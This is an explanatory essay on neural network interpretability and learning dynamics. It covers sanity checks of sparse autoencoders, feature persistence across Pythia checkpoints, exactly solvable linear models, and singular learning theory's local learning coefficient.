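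In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether automated interpretability scores depend on the network having learned anything. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. Pythia includes a checkpoint from step 0, before any training, so they could apply the same procedure to networks with random weights.

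In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. The difference was smaller in larger models. Heap and colleagues also ran a control that gave each occurrence of a token new random numbers as its input, and the scores fell to about chance.

The control points to a likely explanation. Text has plenty of structure before any network processes it, and a random network still gives the same word the same starting vector each time. A feature that responds to one word is easy to find in such a network and easy to describe. To test for this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

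H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token i. The entropy is 0 for a feature that responds to a single token and log n for one that responds equally to n tokens. In trained networks it rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In random networks it stayed low. Heap and colleagues therefore do not claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained networks, only that the usual scores miss the difference.

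Biderman and colleagues recommend comparing a trained model with its own initialisation as a simple way to bring the training process into interpretability. In this case, though, the real initialisation wasn't needed. Heap and colleagues also made random networks from the trained ones by replacing each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, which anyone can do with only the last checkpoint. On the standard measures, these networks came closer to the trained ones than the step-0 checkpoints did, so they are the more demanding comparison.

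*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) later exposed a similar weakness by randomising part of the autoencoder instead of the language model. In one version, the directions in the dictionary kept their random starting values, and in another they could move only slightly away from them. In a third, random numbers set in advance determined which activations would trigger each feature. On activations from Google's Gemma-2-2B, these partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, while ordinary ones scored 0.90. On a test of whether changing a feature changes the model's behaviour in the intended way, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

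Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 features they chose, so they could compare each autoencoder's dictionary with the true features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although those designs accounted for about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. A feature's presence in a dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it, and the same doubt applies to any study that follows dictionary features through training.

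### Features that are prominent because they came first

A network's internal representations can mislead researchers even when every feature in them is real. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen et al., 2024) describes networks trained to compute several properties of each input at once. Some properties were simple, while a harder one required adding four values, each 0 or 1, and then applying a rule to the sum. The networks learned all the properties but represented some more strongly than others, depending on how complex a property was, when the network learned it, how common it was in the data and where it appeared in the output.

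A researcher who ranks the properties by how much of a layer's activity each accounts for might conclude that the network relies mostly on the simple property, although it computes the hard one just as reliably. The last checkpoint is enough to correct this mistake. Its outputs show that the network computes both, and the researcher can change the part of the representation that carries each property and measure the effect.

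It is harder to find out why one property is more prominent, because learning a property earlier and seeing it more often in the data can produce the same kind of imbalance. In a follow-up, *Representation biases* (2025), networks that trained on the hard property first had a smaller gap between the two properties, but some of the gap remained, so the order of learning accounts for only part of the imbalance. The paper notes that a complex property can be represented in many non-equivalent ways, whereas the natural ways to represent a simple linear one are all the same up to a linear transformation. An imbalance in the finished network therefore does not reliably show which property it learned first.

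### Abilities that fade and gains that the average hides

Biderman and colleagues consider induction heads the great success of studying checkpoints. Olsson and colleagues found that these heads formed abruptly, early in training, as in-context learning improved. Other researchers have since altered how these heads form to test whether the link is causal.

According to Biderman and colleagues, Singh and colleagues (2023) found that a network can acquire in-context learning early in training and later lose it. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that as language models memorise a task in their weights, they rely less on induction heads to carry it out.

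If a network loses in-context learning before training ends, tests of the last checkpoint can show that the ability is absent, but not that the network once had it, unless some trace survives in the weights. Similarly, ablating a finished model's induction heads shows how much the model relies on them now, but only a series of checkpoints shows that this reliance has declined.

These findings matter mainly for the question about further training, since an ability that has been weakening for thousands of steps may well keep weakening. Singular learning theory, a theory of learning in models where many weight settings give the same function, offers one explanation of why such temporary structures form and why others later replace them.

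The overall loss can hide such changes. Biderman and colleagues report that Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) found sudden improvements in particular skills beneath smooth loss curves by splitting the loss by type of example. Suppose a network has to learn 100 equally common skills. It learns one every 1,000 steps, and the loss on that skill suddenly drops from 2 to 1. The average loss then falls by 0.01 every 1,000 steps, which looks like a steady slope even though the network learned each skill suddenly. By the end, the loss on every skill is 1, so those final losses can't show which skill the network learned first.

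Early checkpoints also differ from the finished network in more orderly ways. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that a language model's predictions first follow the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of triples. They also describe an analysis of OpenFold, a network that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Its early checkpoints predicted approximately flattened versions of the shapes it finally predicted, as if it had learned one spatial dimension after another. The finished network's predictions show no sign of that sequence.

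### The same algorithm in different components

Comparing checkpoints can also confirm an analysis of the finished network. Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through training in models of several sizes. According to Biderman and colleagues' summary of this work, the high-level mechanisms stayed consistent while the neurons involved in them fluctuated considerably.

A description of the algorithm based only on the last checkpoint would also have been right about the earlier ones, but a list of the neurons involved would have been correct only for the last. Biderman and colleagues conclude that a statement such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" describes a network at the wrong level, because the detail does not last. That objection is fair if the aim is a general account of how language models handle indirect objects. But an engineer who wants to change what one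 finished model does needs to know which neuron is involved, and it doesn't matter that a different neuron detected indirect objects 50,000 steps earlier.

The stability that Tigges and colleagues found may not hold everywhere. Biderman and colleagues also cite studies in which the high-level mechanism itself varied widely between settings, so the networks behaved differently in unusual cases.

### Matching features between checkpoints

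If the components of a mechanism change during training, researchers need a way to match components from one checkpoint to the next. Neurons and attention heads are easy to match because training adjusts the weights in place, but the match is not very informative, since neuron 347 remains neuron 347 even if its function changes completely. Dictionary features have no such fixed identity. Autoencoders trained on different checkpoints list their features in arbitrary order and may divide up the activations differently. Biderman and colleagues note that two autoencoders that differ only in their random seeds can learn different features. Some features will therefore seem to appear or disappear between checkpoints when only the dictionary has changed.

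Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, had to solve this problem in order to follow features through the training of two language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They used seven checkpoints of each model, from steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000, the last being the end of training. At each checkpoint they trained a separate autoencoder on each of four layers. They then matched the features in three steps:

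1. They recorded how strongly every feature fired on the same 20,000 tokens of text.
2. For each layer, they paired the features of one checkpoint with those of the next, using each feature at most once, so that the sum of the correlations between partners was as high as possible.
3. They kept a pair only if its correlation was at least 0.5. A feature without a partner at the earlier checkpoint counted as born, and one without a partner at the later checkpoint counted as dead.

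A correlation of 0.5 is a loose standard, because one feature's activity then accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the other's. Small mismatches can also add up along a chain. If feature A correlates with B at 0.5, and B with C at 0.5, the correlation between A and C can be anything from −0.5 to 1.

Other teams train a single dictionary on several checkpoints together or start each autoencoder from the weights of the previous one. Both methods make features easier to follow, but they build in some continuity, so they could make a feature look more persistent than it is.

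Stecher and colleagues report that features appeared and disappeared about 40 times faster per step in the first 1% of training than afterwards. The spacing of the checkpoints probably inflates this ratio. The first comparison spans 1,000 steps and the second spans 9,000, so if the matching method wrongly counted the same number of features as new each time, the rate per step would seem to fall ninefold. But the total number of new features also fell, from about 1,288,000 to 154,000 in Pythia-160M, counting each feature once for every token on which it fired. The slowdown is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain.

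### Fifty persistent features

A small group of features lasted through most of training. Stecher and colleagues call a feature persistent if they could follow it through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 persistent features in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M, and 73% of those in the smaller model and 59% of those in the larger were already present at step 1,000. This definition favours features that appear early, since one that first appears after step 40,000 cannot qualify. But 37 of the 51 features in the smaller model also met a stricter definition, which required them to be present at all six checkpoints.

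Stecher and colleagues also compared the persistent features at step 1,000 directly with their final forms, which answers the worry about long chains of loose matches. Each feature's firing pattern already correlated highly with its final pattern, but its direction was nearly unrelated to its final direction and kept changing through the rest of training. When they repeated the whole analysis from other random initialisations, the number of persistent features varied by at most 12%, though the features themselves may have differed.

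To find out whether persistent features matter, the researchers ablated all of them at once, across all four layers, and measured how much the loss rose. They did the same with two comparison groups of about the same size. The features form a hierarchy, in which broad features stand above narrower ones that fire on some of the same tokens. One group held non-persistent features from the same layers and the same level of the hierarchy as the persistent ones. The other held features from the bottom of the hierarchy that fired about as often as the persistent ones. The table shows the rise in loss in nats (natural-logarithm units), with 95% confidence intervals. A rise of 0.90 nats means the typical probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 2.5.

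| Features ablated together | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Non-persistent, same level | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Bottom of the hierarchy | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In Pythia-160M the intervals for persistent and non-persistent features overlap over a wide range, so this result alone is weak evidence that persistence matters. The difference is much clearer in Pythia-410M. But the third row counts against the hierarchy. In the larger model, removing features from the bottom does more damage than removing non-persistent features from higher up, the reverse of the order in the smaller model. Stecher and colleagues emphasise that removing persistent features in Pythia-160M does about 91 times as much damage as removing those at the bottom, but that ratio means little because its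 denominator is indistinguishable from zero. In Pythia-410M the ratio is about two.

The ablation method is also unclear. The paper describes it in one place as setting the features to zero and in another as replacing them with their average, and the two can give different results.

In Pythia-160M, persistence alone doesn't make a feature important. A language model could describe 32 of the 51 features with high or medium confidence, including features for connecting words such as "however" and for particular word endings. Ablating these 32 together raised the loss by a negligible 0.001 nats. The other 19 included features for characters that had failed to decode, for fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters and for HTML separators. Ablating those raised the loss by 0.91 nats, with a very wide interval from 0.06 to 2.55. Stecher and colleagues say that their result holds even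 without the features for such fragments, but almost none of the effect on the loss remains when those features are excluded.

All the measurements in the table come from the finished networks. Someone who had the last checkpoint, its autoencoders and a list of the 51 features could have obtained the same numbers without seeing an earlier checkpoint. The training history therefore helped the researchers choose which features to remove, but the importance of those features was already a property of the final weights. This help could be considerable, because Pythia-160M had 2,408 active features at the end, and there are more than 10¹⁰⁰ ways to choose 51 of them. Testing features one at a time would not have worked, because single ablations showed no significant difference between the levels of the hierarchy.

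Stecher and colleagues argue that the last checkpoint gives only a flat list of features, with nothing to distinguish the persistent ones. The last checkpoint doesn't show a feature's age, but it may show other signs of its importance. Features that fired on a wide range of tokens at step 1,000 were far more likely to survive, and the researchers could partly predict from that step which features would persist. How widely and how strongly a feature fires can also be measured at the last checkpoint. The non-persistent features in the second row of the table matched the persistent ones in layer and level, but the paper does not describe matching them by breadth or strength of firing. A direct test would be to choose 51 features by those two properties at the last checkpoint and ablate them together. If the loss rose by close to 0.90 nats, the training history would have been convenient but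 unnecessary for finding the important features.

Another result from the same study depends more heavily on the earlier checkpoints. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active features in the last layer of Pythia-160M fell from 612 to 39, while the whole network's loss kept improving. Training the autoencoder on ten times as much data made almost no difference, so a badly trained autoencoder does not explain the drop. The layer itself changed too. Its largest activations shrank about sevenfold, and its effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions its activity is spread over, fell from 84 at step 80,000 to 28 at step 120,000 and 13 at the end of training.

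The last checkpoint shows the low rank and the few active features, but not how late or how abruptly the layer changed. The low rank alone would not have revealed that anything unusual had happened, since a middle layer of Pythia-410M finished training with an effective rank of only 6 and the autoencoder for that layer still worked.

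## Small models whose learning can be solved exactly

Nobody can calculate how a language model's early weights led to its final ones. For a few very small models, the calculation fits on half a page, and it shows what information about the starting weights training preserves and what it erases.

### Two weights and one training example

Suppose a network with two inputs and two weights, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, is trained on a single example, where the input (1, 1) should give the output 2. If the loss is half the squared error, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight is w₁ + w₂ − 2. Gradient descent therefore moves both weights by the same amount at every step, until they add up to 2.

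| Starting weights | Finished weights | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (5, 5) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (2, −2) | (3, −1) | 2 | 3 |

The starting weights (0, 0) and (5, 5) lead to identical networks, so training erases the difference between them. Starting from (2, −2) leads to a network that fits the training example just as well but outputs 3 for the input (1, 0), where the others output 1.

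We can get each of these answers from the weights, but the starting point explains why one network ended at (3, −1) when (1, 1) also has zero loss. w₁ began 4 larger than w₂, and training never changed the difference. This is a simple case of implicit bias, in which the starting point and the training rule determine which of many weight settings that fit the data equally well the network reaches.

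Someone who knows the training rule and the example can use the finished weights to narrow down where training started. A network that finishes at (3, −1) must have started somewhere on the line w₁ − w₂ = 4, perhaps at (2, −2), (4, 0) or (100, 96), but the finished weights don't reveal where on that line.

Larger linear networks have the same kind of freedom. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows that in two-layer linear networks, weights that act only on input directions missing from the training data can take any value without affecting the training loss.

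### Two weights in a row

Now put the two weights one after the other, so that y = w₂·w₁·x, and train the network to output s when the input is 1. Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, gives

τ · dw₁/dt = w₂(s − w₁w₂)
τ · dw₂/dt = w₁(s − w₁w₂)

where τ sets the unit of time. Multiply the first equation by 2w₁ and the second by 2w₂. The right-hand sides are then the same, so subtracting one from the other leaves

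d(w₁² − w₂²)/dt = 0

The difference between the squares of the two weights stays constant throughout training. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derive this from a symmetry. The symmetry is that multiplying one weight by some number and dividing the other by the same number leaves the output unchanged.

The weights (2, 3) and (1, 6) from the earlier example both multiply the input by 6. But w₂² − w₁² is 5 for the first pair and 35 for the second, so the two networks cannot have started from the same weights. The first could have begun at (0, 2.24) and the second at (0, 5.92). We can tell this difference from the finished weights, but not how long training took or where on its curve of constant w₂² − w₁² each network began.

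### Why learning comes in stages

Saxe and colleagues also worked out how long learning takes. Suppose the two weights start equal, and let u = w₁w₂ be the number by which the network multiplies its input. The equations above then reduce to

τ · du/dt = 2u(s − u)

and the time the network needs to get from u₀ to u_f is

t = (τ/2s) · ln[ u_f(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u_f)) ]

Growth is proportional to u, so a network that starts near zero learns very slowly at first. Learning then speeds up, and slows again as u approaches s.

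A linear network with many inputs and outputs can behave like a collection of these small ones. Saxe and colleagues split the correlations between inputs and outputs into independent patterns, each with its own strength s. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights line up with the patterns, the network learns each pattern as if the others were absent. With u₀ = 0.01, it has half-learned a pattern of strength 3 after 0.95τ and one of strength 1 after 2.30τ.

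Those two periods of learning overlap. A smaller start separates them:

| Starting value u₀ | Strong pattern (s = 3) is 90% learned | Weak pattern (s = 1) is 10% learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.32τ | 1.20τ |
| 0.000001 | 2.85τ | 5.81τ |

The loss falls from 5 to close to 0.5, stays there between 2.85τ and 5.81τ (second row), and then drops to zero. Both drops would look sudden to anyone watching the loss, although the equations contain no sudden event.

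The finished network multiplies the strong pattern by 3 and the weak one by 1. Someone who knew that both had started equally small could infer from these values that the network learned the strong pattern first. But if the weak pattern had started at u₀ = 0.2 and the strong one still at 0.01, the network would have half-learned the weak pattern first, after 0.69τ, and still ended with the same weights (√3 and √3 for the strong pattern, 1 and 1 for the weak). Someone who saw only the finished weights therefore couldn't tell which pattern the network had learned first.

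### From saddle to saddle

During the plateau, the network has learned the strong pattern and barely begun to learn the weak one. It is close to a saddle, a point where the slope of the loss is zero in every direction but a step in some direction would still lower the loss. When training passes near several saddles, researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) argue that one mechanism produces these stages in several kinds of network. They call the repeated parts of a layer its units, which may be neurons, convolutional kernels (small filters that the network applies across an image) or attention heads.

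1. Any point where a small network stops learning corresponds to points where a larger network of the same design also stops, with its extra units idle or redundant. In the larger network these are usually saddles.
2. Under gradient flow, units that are idle or exact copies of one another stay that way. A large network can therefore behave like a small one for a long stretch of training.
3. Near a saddle, some weights grow much faster than the rest. The network leaves with roughly one more unit in use and moves towards the next saddle.

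The network thus goes through solutions of increasing complexity. For attention, this means using one more head at each stage.

In linear networks, the data separates the stages of learning, because strong patterns grow faster than weak ones. In linear attention, a simplified form of attention, the initial weights separate them. A head's growth rate rises roughly with the square of its size, so a small lead becomes decisive. For example, if a head's size u follows du/dt = u², a head that starts at 0.02 reaches 1 at time 49, when a head that started at 0.01 has only reached about 0.02. If growth were proportional to size, the first head would remain twice as large as the second. A researcher can see which head does the computation in the finished network, but would need the initial weights to learn why it was that head.

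### One drop or four

In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) solved a model that does a simple kind of in-context learning. Each prompt contains pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, in which y depends linearly on x, followed by a new x whose y the model must predict. The linear rule changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to work it out from the pairs. Zhang, Singh and colleagues left out the softmax, the step that turns attention scores into proportions, to make the equations tractable.

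They compared two versions of the model. One has separate "key" and "query" weights, as in ordinary attention, where the product of the two determines which positions a head attends to. The other replaces that product with a single matrix, as theorists often do. With the single matrix, the loss stayed on a plateau and then fell once. With separate keys and queries, it fell once for each dimension of x, which made four drops in their simulations. At each drop, the key weights in one head aligned with another principal component of the inputs (a direction in which they vary, taken in order from the most variation to the least). If training stops between drops, the model predicts y using only the components it has learned so far.

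After training converges, both versions approximately perform least-squares regression on the pairs in the prompt, so testing their answers would reveal little about whether they learned the ability in one step or four. Versions that kept the softmax also showed one drop and several drops, respectively, though the proofs don't cover them.

Some recent theory studies models closer to a full transformer. Both *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) and *Focus and Dilution* (2026) find that when training starts from small weights, the key and query weights stay small during an early stage while other weights grow. Researchers cannot derive the stages for transformers of practical size, so they have to measure them.

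### The same function with different hidden activity

In a linear network y = W₂W₁x, the hidden activity h = W₁x can vary a great deal without changing what the network computes. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activity to Qh but leaves every output the same.

Suppose the task is to copy two numbers, and consider the inputs A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 2). In one network, both layers pass the numbers on unchanged, so in the hidden layer A is closer to B than to C. In a second network, the first layer multiplies the first number by 4 and divides the second by 4, and the second layer reverses this. The hidden layer now places B at (4, 0) and C at (0, 0.5), so A is closer to C. The two networks give the same output for every input, but a researcher who used hidden activity to judge which inputs each network treats as similar would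 reach opposite conclusions about them.

The conserved quantity links this difference to the initial weights. If the training inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance, training turns tiny equal weights into the first network. If the weights start at (4, 0) for the first number and (0, 4) for the second, training ends within 1% of the second network.

Braun and colleagues described all the solutions of two-layer linear networks that reach the lowest possible loss. In many of them the hidden activity is almost arbitrary, and the researchers could choose weights that arranged the hidden points in the shape of an elephant. They call these representations task-agnostic. In other solutions the representations are task-specific, meaning that the training data alone determines how similar any two inputs are in the hidden layer. Solutions with the smallest possible weights have task-specific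 representations.

Researchers often compare two networks by measuring how well the hidden activity of one predicts that of the other. When Braun and colleagues did this, the result depended mainly on the type of solution the networks had, and much less on whether they computed the same function.

They then asked what might favour task-specific representations. Resistance to noise in the weights requires them, but good performance on new data and resistance to noise in the inputs do not. In the network with two weights in a row, random errors of variance σ² in each weight add about (w₁² + w₂²)σ² to the squared error. For the function 6x, the increase is 37σ² at the weights (1, 6), 13σ² at (2, 3) and 12σ² when the two weights are equal.

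Braun and colleagues deliberately leave out how training arrives at one solution and not another. Their result therefore shows that inferring function from hidden activity can be misleading, in finished networks and checkpoints alike. It doesn't weaken the case that weights suffice, since anyone with each network's W₁ and W₂ can multiply them and see that two networks compute the same function.

### Without the simplifying assumptions

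These results rest on small steps, clean data, no weight decay and, for the stages, a small start.

Weight decay erases the effect of the starting weights in both two-weight networks. With decay of strength λ, the difference w₁ − w₂ in the first network shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to λ, and w₁² − w₂² in the second shrinks at twice that rate. After enough training, starting at (2, −2) leads to the same weights as starting at (0, 0), slightly below (1, 1), and the strange answer of 3 disappears.

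A training step of ordinary size η multiplies the imbalance w₁² − w₂² by exactly 1 − η²g², where g is the slope of that batch's loss with respect to the product w₁w₂. In the earlier step from weights (2, 3) towards 7, the magnitude of the imbalance fell from 5 to 4.9995. If the data are clean, g goes to zero as the network learns, and most of the imbalance may survive. With noisy targets, g never settles at zero, so a long run can erase the imbalance. For example, it halves roughly every 6,900 steps if η = 0.01 and g is typically about 1. In the first network, the difference of 4 between the weights remains even when the target is noisy, because the only training input is (1, 1) and every step moves both weights equally.

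The stages are easier to disrupt than the conserved quantities. If w₁ starts at 0 and w₂ at 5, w₂ hardly changes, and the network half-learns a pattern in about 0.03τ whether the pattern's strength is 3 or 1. Zhang, Saxe and Latham also note that the same architectures can learn smoothly from other initial weights. The stages also depend on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses a simplified version of Muon, an optimiser that evens out the strength of each update across directions. With it, linear networks no longer learn one direction at a time, and linear attention no longer starts using its heads one at a time.

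Some of the theory also holds for nonlinear networks. The conserved quantity depends on the symmetry between the two weights, and ReLU neurons, which output zero for any negative input, have a similar symmetry. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights (including any bias) and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's output unchanged. Under gradient flow, the difference between the summed squares of its incoming and outgoing weights therefore stays constant. A tanh neuron, whose output levels off for large inputs, has no such symmetry, but when Saxe and colleagues trained a tanh network on one of their tasks, its learning curves resembled those of the linear network. They warned that the resemblance probably depends on the problem.

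Theorists have mainly analysed the beginning of training in deep ReLU networks. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* proves that the best direction for leaving the first saddle has one dominant pattern in the deeper layers. It suggests, but does not prove, that a sequence of saddles follows. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) reports proofs of saddle-to-saddle dynamics for linear networks and, on particular training data, for some two-layer nonlinear networks. It describes the full course of training in deeper networks as an open problem.

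Nonlinear networks can also get stuck during training, so their initial weights can affect how low the loss gets. In a linear network with a wide enough hidden layer, all local minima of the loss are equally low. Sharafi, Martin and Hallerberg (2024), in *On the weight dynamics of learning networks*, trained a network with two hidden neurons and nine adjustable numbers to compute 10x₁ − 2x₂², starting from 4,000 different random settings. With ReLU neurons and a standard initialisation, the final losses fell into three clusters, one of them above 100. With tanh neurons, the highest cluster disappeared. When the initial weights were much larger, the final losses were more spread out, and high losses occurred with both kinds of neuron. All the runs used the same data, and each was long enough that the researchers expected it to have settled. Experiments are needed to determine how much the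 random seed matters in networks of practical size.

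## Singular learning theory: the loss around the weights

In the small linear models, a line or curve of weight settings fits the training data equally well, and the starting point determines where on it training ends. Singular learning theory (SLT) is a mathematical theory of models with this kind of freedom. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his students developed it over about two decades as part of Bayesian statistics, and other researchers now apply it to neural networks. Its central quantity describes the shape of the loss around a weight setting. Researchers need the data to calculate it, but they don't need to know how training reached that setting.

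### Why neural networks are singular

Statisticians call a model regular if it meets two conditions. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives them as follows. First, different parameter settings must give different predictions. Second, the Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the predictions change as the parameters move in each direction, must never be zero in any direction. A straight line fitted to points meets both conditions, because any change to its slope or height gives a different line. A model that fails either condition is singular.

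Neural networks fail both. One reason is that a ReLU neuron's weights can be rescaled without changing the output. But this freedom exists almost everywhere in weight space, so it does little to distinguish one solution from another. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on SLT, calls such symmetries "boring" in Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. He says the theory is interesting because different regions of weight space have different amounts and kinds of freedom.

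A network with two hidden neurons shows how this happens:

f(x) = c₁·tanh(b₁x) + c₂·tanh(b₂x)

If both neurons are in use and b₁ and b₂ differ in size, every small change to the four weights changes the function. If c₂ = 0, the second neuron has no effect, and b₂ can take any value. If b₁ = b₂, the two neurons do the same thing and only the sum c₁ + c₂ matters, so one can rise if the other falls by the same amount. Some weights are therefore free only when the function can be computed with one neuron. These free directions are called degeneracies, a term that also covers directions in which the loss changes very slowly.

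### How fast the low-loss region shrinks

Let w* be a local minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. The loss here is the average over the whole distribution of possible data, and not over one finite sample. As the tolerance ε falls, the region shrinks. Near zero its volume follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

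The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), and the whole number m is the multiplicity. When m = 1, the logarithm disappears and the volume is proportional to ε^λ.

With two weights, the volume is an area, and we can calculate it exactly. Let both weights lie between −1 and 1, with the minimum at (0, 0).

- For the loss **w₁² + w₂²**, the region is a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1.
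- For **(w₁ + w₂)²**, the region is a strip along the line w₁ = −w₂. Only its width depends on ε. The area is 4√ε − ε, so λ = ½.
- For **w₁²·w₂²**, the region is a cross with arms along both axes. The area is 4√ε·(1 + ½ ln 1/ε), so λ is again ½, but the logarithm makes m = 2.

| Loss | Area at ε = 0.01 | Area at ε = 0.0001 | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 1 | 1 |
| (w₁ + w₂)² | 0.39 | 0.040 | ½ | 1 |
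| w₁²·w₂² | 1.32 | 0.22 | ½ | 2 |

When the tolerance becomes 100 times stricter, the disc shrinks 100-fold, the strip about 10-fold and the cross about 6-fold. A low λ means many nearby settings remain almost as good as w*. Lau and colleagues also describe λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights precisely enough to halve an error that is already small.

The strip and the cross are the loss shapes of the two networks from the exactly solvable models. Training w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ on the single input (1, 1) gives a loss proportional to (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², which is the strip moved sideways. Training a·b·x to output 0 gives a loss proportional to a²b², which is the cross. At the centre of the cross, either weight can change alone without raising the loss, but changing both raises it.

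In a regular model with d weights, the loss near the minimum looks like a sum of d squares, and λ is d/2. If a model has ten weights but its loss looks like a sum of only eight squares, λ is 4. In simple cases like these, 2λ is the number of constrained directions. But λ need not be a multiple of ½. For the loss w₁²·w₂⁴ it is ¼, because the loss rises slowly as w₂ moves away from zero. For any product of the form w₁^(2k₁)·w₂^(2k₂)·…, λ is the smallest value of 1/(2k), and m is the number of weights that share that value.

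Watanabe extended this rule to any analytic loss (one that equals its own power series near each point) using Hironaka's resolution of singularities, a theorem of algebraic geometry. The theorem provides a change of coordinates that turns the loss into such products, with a correction for how the new coordinates stretch the space. Finding the coordinates is hard, and mathematicians know exact values of λ for only a few kinds of network. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) therefore gives only upper bounds, even though its networks have a single hidden layer.

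### Free energy and sudden changes of solution

A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all settings of the weights instead of choosing one. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability density φ(w) to every setting w. After seeing n examples, it multiplies each setting's density by the probability that setting assigned to the examples. This factor is e^(−n·L_n(w)), because the loss L_n(w) is the average negative log probability of the examples. Rescaling the result so that it integrates to 1 gives the posterior.

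The posterior probability of the region around a minimum w* is proportional to the integral of e^(−n·L_n(w))·φ(w) over the region. The negative logarithm of this integral is the region's free energy, F, so a low free energy means a high posterior probability. Watanabe's main result is that for large n

F ≈ n·L(w*) + λ·ln n

A rough argument shows why. Settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum each contribute a factor close to e^(−n·L(w*)), and the contribution from settings with higher loss soon becomes negligible. The settings that count fill a volume V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ). Multiplying the factor by the volume and taking the negative logarithm gives the formula.

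The first term grows faster than the second, so a more accurate solution is always preferred given enough data, though it may take a lot. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 2, while solution B has a loss of 0.08 and λ = 10.

| Samples n | F for A | F for B | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 113.8 | 149.1 | about 2 × 10¹⁵ to 1 for A |
| 3,000 | 316.0 | 320.1 | 57 to 1 for A |
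| 3,200 | 336.1 | 336.7 | 1.8 to 1 for A |
| 3,500 | 366.3 | 361.6 | 112 to 1 for B |
| 10,000 | 1,018.4 | 892.1 | about 10⁵⁵ to 1 for B |

The two free energies are equal at about 3,230 samples. Nearly all the probability moves from A to B within a few hundred samples on either side of that point, although neither solution has changed. This is a Bayesian phase transition. As data arrive, the posterior of a regular model narrows around one setting, but in a singular model it can jump between different solutions, each with a lower loss and a higher λ than the last.

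If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower λ has the higher posterior probability. A difference of 1 in λ gives odds of 10,000 to 1 after 10,000 samples. Wang and Murfet (2026) use this in *Patterning*, where they change the training data to raise the LLC of a solution they don't want.

The approximation leaves out smaller terms, including one for the prior volume of each region. If those terms added 5 to the free energy of B, the switch would come almost 300 samples later. Murfet told Filan that nobody knows all of these smaller terms, so the theory alone could not guarantee that such transitions occur, even in toy networks. He said that he and his colleagues had to look for them.

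### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues estimate λ instead from how much the loss rises, on average, when the weights wander around w*:

λ̂ = nβ · (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/ln n

E averages over settings w drawn from a flattened posterior, proportional to e^(−nβ·L_n(w)), that stays near w*. For a loss of w² in one direction, this distribution is a bell curve with variance 1/(2nβ), so the average rise in loss is also 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives ½, the correct λ. In general the average rise is about λ/(nβ). With β = 1/ln n, n times the average loss is then n·L(w*) + λ ln n, which is the free energy. Watanabe had already used this β to estimate free energies for whole models.

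For solution B with 10,000 samples, β is 0.109 and nβ is 1,086. If the loss were 0.08 at the minimum and averaged 0.0892 nearby, λ̂ would be 1,086 × 0.0092, or about 10.

To draw the settings, the researchers use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which resembles ordinary training with two additions. Each step changes the weights by

Δw = (δ/2)·[ −nβ·∇L_B(w) + γ·(w* − w) ] + noise

where δ sets the step size and L_B is the loss on a small random batch. The procedure runs as follows.

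1. Start at the trained weights w*.
2. Compute the slope of the loss on a batch and move downhill, as in training.
3. Pull the weights back towards w* with strength γ. Without this pull they might drift to a different minimum.
4. Add a random number with variance δ to every weight, which keeps the weights from settling.
5. Record the loss, and repeat many times.
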